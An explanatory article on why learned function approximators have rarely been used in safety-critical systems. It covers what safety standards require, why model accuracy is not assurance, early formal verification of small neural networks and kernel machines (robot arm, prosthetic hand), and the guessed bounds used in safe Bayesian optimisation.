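# Why neural networks and kernel machines have been kept out of safety-critical roles, and what it would take to assure them

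## The claim, and what safety standards ask of software

Neural networks and kernel machines are learned function approximators, which are mathematical functions whose numerical settings an algorithm fits to data. No programmer writes their mapping from inputs to outputs by hand. For example, nobody can write down a rule that tells a pedestrian from a lamp post in every photograph, so engineers collect photographs labelled with the right answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the settings until the function closely reproduces those answers. Engineers hope it will do as well on new photographs.

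Engineers call a function safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators, railway signals, flight controls and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For more than twenty years, researchers have argued that learned function approximators are seldom used in these roles because they lack safety assurance. Safety assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence an outsider can check, that a system's risk is tolerable.

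### The two kinds of model

A small neural network takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and passes them to a layer of hidden units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds a constant, and sends the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results:

f(x) = d + Σⱼ cⱼ σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ aⱼᵢ xᵢ)

Here i indexes the inputs and j the hidden units, and training sets the values of a, b, c and d. With enough hidden units, a function of this form can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Deep networks stack many such layers and may contain billions of weights.

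A kernel machine stores training examples s₁, s₂ and so on, and compares each new input with them:

f(x) = b + Σₙ wₙ k(sₙ, x)

The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice equals 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so nearby examples dominate the output. Training chooses the weights wₙ and the constant b. The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine. It sorts inputs into classes by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples (*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, 2021).

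### The claim as its authors made it

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella wrote that neural networks, "in spite of some exceptions", were confined to systems that meet only the lowest safety integrity levels, which industry uses to rank how dependable a safety function must be. They gave as the main reason "the absence of effective safety assurance methods". In their account, misbehaviour is hard to rule out by traditional means because nobody can test every possible input, and testing a sample yields only a probabilistic guarantee. They offered a small-scale remedy, an algorithm that proves a network's output stays within set bounds.

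Eight years later, Tacchella and Pulina made the point again with Leofante and Narodytska in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018). They described traditional applications as "mostly confined to systems without safety or security requirements", and again attributed this to the lack of effective methods to guarantee correct behaviour. They listed three exceptions, all involving vehicles that can kill people: Charles Jorgensen's work on neural aircraft control (1997), a network by Bojarski and colleagues that learned to steer a car (2016), and a network by Julian and colleagues that compressed the decision rules of an aircraft collision avoidance system (2016).

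The 2010 sentence allows a network inside a safety function as long as little depends on it, while the 2018 sentence puts most networks outside safety functions altogether. Both papers make the statement in passing in their introductions, and neither gives a count of deployed systems.

Most of this literature is about neural networks, but the complaint also applies to kernel machines. Leofante and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning in physical domains*, called safety "a standing challenge" for agents that learn by acting in the physical world. They used automated reasoning to prove bounds on the predictions of support vector regression, the version of the support vector machine that outputs a number. The 2021 *Review of Formal Methods* reports only one verification method for support vector machines, by Ranzato and Zanella, and so omits at least this earlier work on regression. One advantage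 of kernel machines is that firm error bounds can be derived for kernel regression. *KPC* (2020), a paper on control, does this by considering every function in the mathematical family that the kernel defines. Such a bound holds only if the true function belongs to that family, and an engineer has to argue for that on other grounds.

The claim is still being made. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, wrote that difficulty with safety-critical uses had "sharply limited" machine learning's productive impact and would continue to do so.

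### An observation and an explanation

The claim combines an observation with an explanation. The observation is that learned function approximators are rare in safety-critical roles, which a survey of deployed systems could confirm or refute. The explanation is that a lack of assurance keeps them out, and this could be wrong even if the observation is right.

Perhaps engineers did not need neural networks or kernel machines in safety-critical roles. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post on the 2010 paper, points out that the network in the paper's robot-arm example learned to predict the position of the arm's tip from the angles of its joints, although ordinary geometry gives that position exactly. Much of control engineering is like this. Where a conventional controller with a known formula already works, a learned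 replacement adds risk for little gain, however much assurance methods improve.

Cost may also have kept learned components out of safety-critical roles. High integrity levels require redundancy, more testing and tighter design limits for any software, and a learned component adds the expense of gathering data that cover the conditions of use. Liability gives manufacturers another reason for caution. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that courts treat the international standards bodies' documents as a guide to the profession's view of how things should be, even when they are purely advisory. A manufacturer that departs from them therefore has a weak defence if its product injures someone.

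If learned functions have been kept out of safety-critical roles for lack of assurance, they should appear mainly where somebody has found a way to assure them or where another component guards against their errors. If they have been kept out because conventional methods suffice, they should appear first where those methods fail, whether or not they have been assured. Camera vision seems to fit the second explanation. Ladkin says that how to verify learned software in safety-critical uses is an open question, but observes that road vehicles use automated vision anyway because of what it can do.

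### What the standards require

Three documents set most of the expectations. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C governs software on aircraft. They differ in vocabulary and detail, but the work proceeds in much the same way under each.

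Safety assessment starts well before anyone writes code. Engineers list the machine's hazards, estimate how often each might hurt someone and how badly, and compare the resulting risk with what society will tolerate. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the tolerable level depends on context, so the same aircraft faces different limits in commercial and military service. Where the risk is too high, the engineers add a safety function, such as a valve that shuts when pressure rises, and specify how dependable it must be.

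That specification is the integrity level. IEC 61508 has four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that runs continuously, the dangerous failure rate must be between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour at SIL 1, and between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour at SIL 4. The National Academies suggest, for example, SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight control. ISO 26262 uses its own scale, from A up to D, and DO-178C grades software from E, where failure has no effect on safety, to A, where failure could be catastrophic.

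Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from records of relays that have worn out. A software fault, however, is present from the start but has no effect until particular conditions arise. In the Norwegian university text *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) notes that reliability calculations cannot always include such systematic faults. The standards therefore regulate how people build software, with stricter requirements at higher safety levels.

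Engineers turn each hazard into a safety requirement for the system, then into requirements for the software, then into a design and then into code. At every step they record the links in both directions. This traceability lets a reviewer trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves, and any requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Code that serves no requirement is suspect, because it might do something nobody intended.

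Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a demanding form called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program warns the pilot when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. Three tests are enough: one with the aircraft low and the gear up, which should trigger the warning, and two that should not, one high with the gear up and the other low with the gear down. If no test runs a particular branch of the program, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

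Finally, the engineers assemble the evidence. In many industries they present it as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Judged by its results, the discipline works. At the 2022 rate, a person who took one commercial jet flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident, according to figures the National Academies quote.

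### Where a learned function breaks the chain

By the formula above, a toy network with six inputs and three hidden units has 25 adjustable numbers: eighteen input weights, three constants, three output weights and a final constant. A reviewer can't trace any one of them to a specific requirement, because training adjusted all 25 together to reduce the total error on the examples. Tracing is no easier in a network with a billion weights, which is also too large for anyone to inspect by hand.

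The difficulty begins with writing the requirement. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes conventional software as deductive, because people write the rules and the program carries them out. Machine learning is inductive, because the rules are derived from data. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is therefore its set of training examples. But a set of labelled photographs specifies the right output only for those photographs. A test engineer cannot check code against a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", because no one has a suitable definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

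Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve. The code that evaluates either formula is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single test input can run every line. The test suite then reaches full coverage, but the engineer learns almost nothing about how the function behaves on other inputs. The weights determine the behaviour that matters, and the coverage tool treats them as data.

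Measuring coverage of the inputs instead is also difficult. According to the National Academies, camera, radar and laser data have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, which makes it hard to say what region a training set covers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, adds that training on more and more ordinary cases can make a model fit rare but equally real ones less well. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested.

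The same document allows for an easier case, where science already understands the relation between inputs and output. A model can then be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets the existing requirements. The robot arm's geometry would be an example. But a conventional formula would also work in such cases, and engineers mostly want learning where no scientific model exists.

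Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's engineering blog, reports that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at every level above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. A developer may still use such a technique and justify it to the assessor, but in practice people have read the recommendation as a ban. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) refers to industry where AI "was previously forbidden". Planned guidance for an amendment to a railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, acknowledges a potential for machine learning, but in areas that are not safety-critical.

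The rule itself is therefore a further explanation, and it fits the 2010 wording closely. If the general standard advises against AI above SIL 1, one would expect to find networks only at the lowest integrity levels, whatever the state of verification research. The rule is not independent of missing assurance, since its drafters presumably wrote it because they saw no way to check such software. But if assurance methods improved tomorrow, the table in IEC 61508-3 would still read "not recommended" until a committee changed it.

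Conventional software once faced similar doubts. Lundteigen recounts that safety systems ran on electromechanical relays before the 1980s, and that many engineers distrusted programmable controllers when they arrived because their logic was less transparent than wiring, harder to verify and too easy to modify, and because faults could lie hidden for years. People now raise similar objections to neural networks. Industry answered the earlier objections over the following decade with new methods and, in 1998, with IEC 61508. This gives some reason to expect that the objections to neural networks will be answered too, though engineers can at least read a conventional program line by line.

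### Why accuracy is not assurance

Even a very accurate model can fall far short of the reliability that safety-critical roles require. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time and that a vehicle consults ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour and gets about 36 of them wrong. Aircraft designers limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. If every error were catastrophic, the classifier would have to make fewer than three errors in every hundred trillion decisions to meet that limit.

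The comparison is crude and misleads in both directions. Most errors do no harm. A car that mistakes a van for a truck will still brake for it, and a pedestrian missed in one frame at a hundred metres may be detected in the next. The relevant measure is the rate of errors that lead to an accident, which depends on the rest of the machine and on where it operates. Overall accuracy does not reveal that rate, because it counts mistaking a van for a truck and missing a pedestrian equally.

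Errors also cluster, because consecutive frames are not independent. Five pictures taken within half a second show the same person in the same odd coat against the same low sun, and a network that fails on one will probably fail on all five. The 36 errors may well arrive in a single run of three or four seconds. A filter that lets the vehicle act on an answer only when five frames in a row agree would probably not stop such a run. The filter would be enough if errors were independent. Five errors in a row, at one in a thousand each, would then have a probability of one in a thousand trillion, which over 36,000 decisions comes to about four in a hundred billion per hour, well below the aircraft limit.

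The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the difference. The classifier almost certainly falls short, but the size of the gap means little because its accuracy is measured per image, while aircraft limits count failures per hour. Testing cannot easily close the gap either, since showing a very low failure rate by trial takes an enormous amount of failure-free operation.

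Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, said machine-learning researchers have generally cared about accuracy in the average case and safety engineers about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system works until they can vouch for it, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises everywhere. Benchmark scores reward generalisation but don't show whether engineers can vouch for a system within a restricted domain.

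The committee argues that engineers should assume the learned component will fail more often than the target allows, and design the whole system to compensate. Such a system would include radar and laser sensors that still work when the camera's classifier does not, and components that detect faults. The committee also wants learned components to report their uncertainty, so that a car slows down when its classifier has low confidence. This approach moves the burden of assurance to the surrounding parts. It also requires the classifier to report high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and someone has to check that learned behaviour.

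### The gap in 2021 and in 2025

Tambon and colleagues analysed 217 papers published between January 2015 and September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. The topics included robustness, uncertainty, explanation, verification and safe learning by trial and error, and some papers addressed certification directly. The review defined certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements, and found that no method existed for certifying machine-learning software in this sense. Researchers kept testing on the same few datasets and types of model, and mostly studied each topic separately.

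The regulators' ideas were also unfinished. The US Federal Aviation Administration had proposed three "overarching properties" as an alternative to DO-178C: the specified behaviour should match what people want, the implementation should match the specification, and any part of the implementation that the specification doesn't require should do no unacceptable harm. Tambon and colleagues thought these might suit learned components better, but they had no checklist, which made them hard to enforce, and few had adopted them. The European aviation regulator had published the first concept paper in a longer effort.

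None of this shows how often companies were using learned components anyway. A second survey from the same year gives some evidence against the original claim. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021) began from the worry that machine learning was entering safety-critical systems too quickly. Among 140 papers from selected conferences and journals, it found 38 on using machine learning in the design of such systems, 36 on the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 that used it as an outside tool for analysing safety, with some papers in more than one group. At two transport conferences examined separately, papers on putting learning into vehicles far outnumbered papers on whether the result was safe, and one of the conferences had no papers on safety in six years. These figures count papers rather than products, but they are hard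 to reconcile with a field that stays away from safety-critical uses until it has assurance.

In a report describing the field at the end of 2024, the National Academies found that the gap remained. They say that learned models are statistical, opaque and untrustworthy outside the range of their training data, and that the models have difficulty detecting when an input falls outside that range. They add that tiny deliberate changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. They acknowledge progress in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a stated set, but say that the methods need to scale much further.

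The report differs from the older papers, however, on how rare safety-critical uses are. It states that deep learning "is being applied in safety-critical applications" and names medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles, avionics, unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles, and mobile robots. The list mixes products with experiments and does not sort them by integrity level. The 2010 wording could therefore still be correct, because a learned component may be part of a dangerous machine without performing its most critical function. The list is stronger evidence against the unqualified claim that safety-critical uses are rare.

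The explanation is also open to question. According to the committee, developers have deployed systems in public "without ensuring the safety properties that can keep the public safe", so the lack of assurance evidently did not stop them. It can keep a product out only where somebody has the power to demand evidence before use. Aviation regulators have that power, but US regulators of road vehicles do not, because manufacturers certify their own cars.

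## Early automated checks on robot arms and prosthetic hands

Regulators can demand evidence of safety only if developers have a way to produce it. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella tried to produce it for neural networks by automatic proof, using a robot arm as their test case. They knew of no earlier formal verification of neural networks. Tacchella and others later applied the idea to kernel machines, including one that controls a prosthetic hand.

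### Proving a bound on the arm's network

Pulina and Tacchella's network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's joint angles. The arm was a PUMA 500, an industrial manipulator with six rotating joints. The network had three hidden units, and they trained it on 141 simulated examples. They considered motion safe within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and the tip lay inside that region in every example. They called the network safe if its prediction stayed within a stated range for every permitted combination of joint angles.

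The network performed well on average, with a root-mean-square error of 2.4 centimetres on examples left out of training, but its worst error was 12.3 centimetres.

The method calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6, and a computer can add such ranges as easily as single numbers. The S-shaped curve σ in each hidden unit is harder to handle, because no known algorithm is guaranteed to settle every question about formulas that contain exponentials. Pulina and Tacchella therefore covered the curve with a staircase of boxes. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of width p. With p = 0.5, each box is 0.5 wide and 0.125 high, and the boxes contain the whole curve. The resulting abstract network outputs a range that always contains the real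 network's output.

The next step uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. It searches for joint angles at which the abstract network's range extends past the safety limits. If none exist, the real network is safe too, because its outputs lie inside the abstract ranges. If the solver finds some, the real network may be unsafe, or the boxes may just be too large. To find out which, the program runs the real network on the midpoint of the angles the solver returned. If the output is beyond the limits, the counterexample is real and the network is unsafe. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so the program divides p by 1.1 and tries again with smaller boxes.

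Software engineers already used such loops, which they call abstraction refinement. Microsoft checked Windows device drivers with one, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. In the usual version, the spurious counterexample also shows where the abstraction needs more detail, whereas Pulina and Tacchella shrank every box equally. In exact arithmetic, their method is sound, meaning that it never calls an unsafe network safe. But the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, and the *Review* lists this difference among the common limits of verification tools.

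Within two seconds the program found joint angles for which the network's predicted position fell outside the intended range of ±0.35 metres. It also found violations of ±0.45 and ±0.55. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than intended. That proof took eleven rounds and about six seconds, by which time p had shrunk to roughly 0.19. Proving a slightly wider range of ±0.6 took only one round.

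### Why interval bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic loses information when the same input reaches the output by two routes. A network with two hidden units is enough to show it. Instead of the S-shaped curve, these units use the function that most modern networks prefer, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2

The first term ranges over [0, 2] and the second over [0, 1]. Interval subtraction pairs the lowest value of each term with the highest value of the other, which gives [−1, 2]. The true range is only [0, 1], because the second term is zero up to x = 1, so y = x, and beyond that y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

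Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The interval bound of 2 raises an alarm, but the midpoint x = 1 gives y = 1, so the alarm is spurious. One way to refine is to cut the input into pieces of width 0.5 and bound each separately:

| Piece of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
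| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The upper bound on y is at most 1.5 in every piece, which proves the specification. Pieces of width w prove that y ≤ 1 + w, so proving y ≤ 1.1 takes twenty pieces. No finite number of pieces can prove y ≤ 1, even though it is true.

Splitting each input's range into pieces takes almost no computation when there is only one input. With ten inputs, four pieces per input make 4¹⁰ boxes, about a million, and twenty pieces per input make about ten trillion. A small camera image has thousands of inputs.

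Keeping x as a symbol avoids much of this. If the verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, it can simplify the formula on each side and obtain the exact range from two pieces. The amount of computation then depends on the number of units, because each one that can switch may double the number of pieces, so thirty such units could require a billion pieces.

Greater precision made the solver much slower, even for the arm's network of three hidden units. Pulina and Tacchella timed it on an easy range, ±0.65 metres, and it took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, half a minute with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later evaluated the leading solvers of the time on similar networks. Solvers that received the whole network as a single formula could handle no more than about 20 hidden units.

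A successor to their tool handles somewhat larger networks. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues used it to prove design requirements for networks with 30 to 90 hidden units that imitate a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Production cars use a conventional control law for this, and the team trained its networks on that law's outputs. For each unit, the tool's user can choose between the exact split and an enclosure that takes less computation. Specialised verifiers now handle much larger networks.

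### Repairing the network with its near misses

A spurious counterexample is an input for which the abstract network's output exceeds the limits but the real network's does not. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that such inputs mark weak spots in the real network too. One such input was a set of joint angles for which the network put the tip at 0.484 metres, while the simulator put it at 0.17. They added this example to the training data with the simulator's answer and retrained the network. They could then prove that its output stayed within ±0.4 metres, compared with ±0.575 before. Adding a second example narrowed the range to ±0.355. For comparison, they trained ten networks in each round with one randomly chosen extra example instead. The best of these reached ±0.47 in the first round and ±0.4 in the second.

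This kind of repair needs the right answer for each added example, but networks are most useful where nobody has a formula that supplies it. The automatic version of the method therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. This tightened the provable range to ±0.45 metres, though Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the improvement. They also found that adding a single example sometimes made a previously proved bound unprovable, so a repaired network needs verifying again from scratch.

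The proof shows only that the network's prediction stays in range, not that it is right. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* points out that clamping is a simpler way to keep the prediction in range, since one line of code can replace any output above 0.35 with 0.35. A network that always answered zero would also satisfy the property. If the real tip swung out to 0.5 metres while the network predicted 0.3, the proof would still hold and the arm could still hit somebody. Nobody depended on this network, which ran only against a simulator.

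According to the same blog post, Pulina and Tacchella turned in 2011 to a harder case, the forces and torques inside an arm, and to a property they called local safety: an input close to a training example should give an output close to that example's. This property, which a clamp cannot guarantee, is a form of what researchers now call local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change the output by more than a stated amount.

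### The same idea for kernel machines

A kernel machine is a sum of similarity terms, and interval bounds are loose for it in the same way. Take two stored examples, at 0 and at 1, each with weight 1:

f(x) = exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²), with x between 0 and 1

Each term is at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives f ≤ 2. But the first term reaches 1 only at x = 0 and the second only at x = 1, so f never reaches 2. If the range is split at 0.5, the term that peaks in the other half is at most exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, so f ≤ 1.78. Splitting the range into eight pieces lowers the bound to 1.65. The true maximum is 1.56, at x = 0.5.

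Real kernel machines may add up thousands of such terms, some with negative weights, over many inputs. In 2016, Leofante and Tacchella used a solver to prove bounds on support vector regression that hold as long as the inputs satisfy stated conditions. In their setting each new data point requires a physical trial, so the learning algorithm requests data only where they should improve accuracy most. They compared the results with Gaussian processes, another family of kernel methods, whose predictions come with bounds. Those bounds concern the unknown function behind the data, whereas the solver's proof concerns the learned function.

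For a classifier, the natural property to verify is robustness of the label. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) set out to prove that a support vector machine gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given one. They use abstract interpretation, which runs the classifier on a simplified description of a whole set of inputs at once. The simplest such description uses intervals. Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the weakness of intervals with a classifier that has two inputs and four stored examples, and assigns the class by the sign of a score. When each coordinate of the point (5, 1) can move by up to 1, the score is always positive, but interval analysis only bounds it between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't show whether the label stays the same.

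Ranzato and Zanella's remedy keeps track of where each uncertainty came from. They write the two coordinates as 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, where each ε can be anything from −1 to 1, and carry these symbols through the calculation. A third symbol, εᵣ, absorbs the error introduced by squaring. Much of the uncertainty then cancels, and the score comes out as

1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753εᵣ

Its lowest possible value is 1.635 − 0.681 − 0.001 − 0.753 = 0.200. This is above zero, which proves that the label is robust around this point.

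The tests used two standard sets of 784-pixel greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The method ran quickly, and it proved a significantly higher share of images robust for support vector machines than DeepPoly, a comparable verifier, did for neural networks. This doesn't establish that support vector machines are more robust, since DeepPoly's approximations may have been looser. Each proof also covers only one known image and its close neighbours. It doesn't show that the label is correct or how the model will handle the next image a camera takes.

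### A prosthetic hand that must not let go

A prosthetic hand has no exact formula like those available for the robot arm and the cruise control. Sensors on the skin of the forearm pick up the electrical activity of the muscles, which differs from person to person, and a learned function has to work out which movement the wearer intends. It often gets this wrong. In *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) say that decades of research have not yet put a widely accepted self-powered arm prosthesis into clinics, and that reliable control is one of the biggest obstacles. This suggests that learned functions are also scarce in such roles because some of them don't yet work well enough, whatever anyone can prove about them.

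Guidotti and colleagues addressed a fault that can make a prosthetic hand drop an object when the wearer tries to grip it harder. The wearer trains the controller by resting, making a fist, and bending the wrist each way, all at a comfortable strength. If the wearer later feels an object slipping and grips harder than in training, the controller is working outside its training data, where a nonlinear function can take any value. In their example, the predicted grip weakens as the muscles work harder and falls to zero at about twice the trained effort, so the hand opens.

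To state the requirement precisely, they drew a straight line through the space of sensor readings. It starts at the average reading at rest, where t = 0, passes through the average reading for a full-strength trained grip at t = 1, and continues beyond it. Physiological studies suggest that muscle signals stay roughly on such a line as effort increases. The specification requires a predicted activation of at least 1, which means full closure, whenever t ≥ 1.

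The controller was a sum of cosines that approximated a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel. The researchers used a solver that handles cosines directly, up to a small numerical tolerance, to search for a value of t that broke the rule. When the solver found one, they generated artificial readings around that point, labelled them with the activation that a straight-line response would give, and retrained the controller. They repeated the search and retraining until no violation remained. Artificial readings were practical because collecting real ones would require the wearer to clench repeatedly at full force.

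The experimenters compared three controllers: the original, one repaired with the solver, and one repaired with a simple grid search that checked points 0.001 apart along the line. Eighteen able-bodied people each wore a bracelet with eight sensors and steered a virtual hand on a screen into target positions. In the first experiment, with six people, the solver-repaired controller succeeded in 79% of tasks, and the three controllers' success rates did not differ significantly. In the second, with the other twelve, the experimenters scaled the predicted activation down by a quarter, so people had to push past their trained effort. The original controller then succeeded in 15% of tasks, the solver-repaired one in 47% and the grid-repaired one in 46%.

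The second experiment shows that the fault is real and that repair removes much of its effect. But the experimenters provoked the fault deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much a wearer would gain in ordinary use. In the first experiment, there was no clear gain in success rate. The proof also brought no measurable benefit over the grid search, which is unsurprising because the specification covers a single line and a fine grid checks almost all of it. With a known limit on how steeply the function can change, the grid itself would amount to a proof. A solver becomes more useful as the number of dimensions grows, but Guidotti and colleagues expect its running time to rise dramatically too.

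They describe the work as the first time anyone had verified and repaired a learned model with such a solver and then deployed it in a safety-critical setting. "Deployed" overstates what they did, since the hand existed only on a screen and a failure could not harm anyone. They also say they cannot yet claim the method works in daily life, where movement, added weights, fatigue and shifting electrodes all matter. Extreme flexion or muscle fatigue would move the signals off the line.

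In a companion paper, *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) tried a repair that takes less computation and needs no artificial data. Once the cosines have been computed, the controller's output is a weighted sum, so a requirement such as "at this unsafe point, the output must be at least 1" is a linear constraint on the weights. Standard linear programming can then find a small change to the weights that satisfies all such constraints. On recordings from 18 people, the repair took less than three minutes on average. For a controller with 300 cosine terms, the mean squared error rose from 0.0005 to 0.0012 in the most favourable setting. Guidotti and colleagues call the result mathematically guaranteed to be safe, but they check only evenly spaced points on the line, so the guarantee covers only those points.

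*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) later applied a related repair to a neural network that controls a real powered prosthesis. Its guarantee covers every unsafe sample the developers have found, but they may not have found them all.

### What a Gaussian process's band guarantees

All these methods prove properties of the learned function, which is completely known, including its weights. But an engineer usually wants to know about the machine or patient that the function is supposed to describe, and Gaussian processes address that question. At each input x, they give a prediction μ(x), which is itself a kernel machine, and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near the data and grows away from them. (This σ is unrelated to the S-shaped curve.) The prediction and uncertainty together form a band, μ(x) ± βσ(x).

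It is tempting to set β = 2 and read the band as 95% certain. That reading is correct for one input chosen in advance, if the unknown function really is a random draw from the family that the kernel describes. Safety requires more. The machine is one fixed thing, and the band must contain its true behaviour at every input and at every stage of data collection, with an overall probability of at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this:

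β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise level assumed in the fitting, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of similarities between all pairs of data points. A computer can evaluate everything after the plus sign. The difficulty is B, an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how large and how wiggly the function is, in a way that depends on the kernel.

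The norm is easy to calculate for a function whose formula is known. It is the square root of a sum over every pair of terms, where each pair contributes the product of its two weights and the similarity between its centres. For the two-term function above, that gives √(1 + 1 + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 1.65. With this kernel, a function's value can never exceed its norm, and the maximum here was 1.56.

This also explains why β = 2 can fail. Far from any data, the prediction returns to 0 and σ(x) to 1, so the band is ±β. A function with norm 10 may reach 10 there, and a band of ±2 would not contain it.

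Nobody can calculate the norm of an unknown function or read it directly from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that a function fitted to the data tends to have a lower norm than the true function, and it is underestimating the norm that is dangerous. If the true function lies outside the kernel's family, perhaps because it changes more sharply than the kernel allows, no finite B is correct.

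### When engineers guess the assumptions

These bands matter most in safe Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning a machine while it runs. An engineer might use it to find the best settings for a robot's controller when bad settings would make the robot crash. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if the bottom of the band shows that performance there will stay above a safety threshold. The original version also uses a limit on how steeply performance can change. If performance at a tested setting is at least 5 points above the threshold and can change by at most 10 points per unit, every setting within half a unit is safe. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants for robot learning, controller tuning and automated deep brain stimulation.

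Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the calculated β with a guess, typically 2, 3 or 4. The older formulas gave bands so wide that the algorithm could hardly explore, and nobody knew the norm. The mathematical guarantee no longer applies when β is guessed. This is some evidence against the view that missing assurance keeps learned functions out of risky uses, because the researchers behind these implementations chose an algorithm for its safety guarantee and then ran it without one.

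Fiedler and colleagues tested whether the guess did harm. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed to for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with a correct limit on the slope. It still tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

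Those numbers come from a hard test. The data covered only a quarter of the range over which Fiedler and colleagues checked the band, and in the SafeOpt runs the safety threshold lay just below the function's average, so a large share of the settings was unsafe. They acknowledge that guessed values have worked in real applications, but an engineer can't adjust a guess by trial and error when a single error may wreck the robot or injure a patient.

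They offered two remedies. One is to calculate β with the formula above, which gives bands narrow enough to use but still requires the norm. The other, an algorithm called LoSBO, bases safety on the slope limit L and a known bound on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. An engineer can at least argue about L in physical terms, since it limits how fast performance can change as a setting changes. Estimating L from data won't work, because the measurements would themselves have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have used the slope-based approach to tune a car's steering controller, but that finding a valid limit is "not trivial" in practice.

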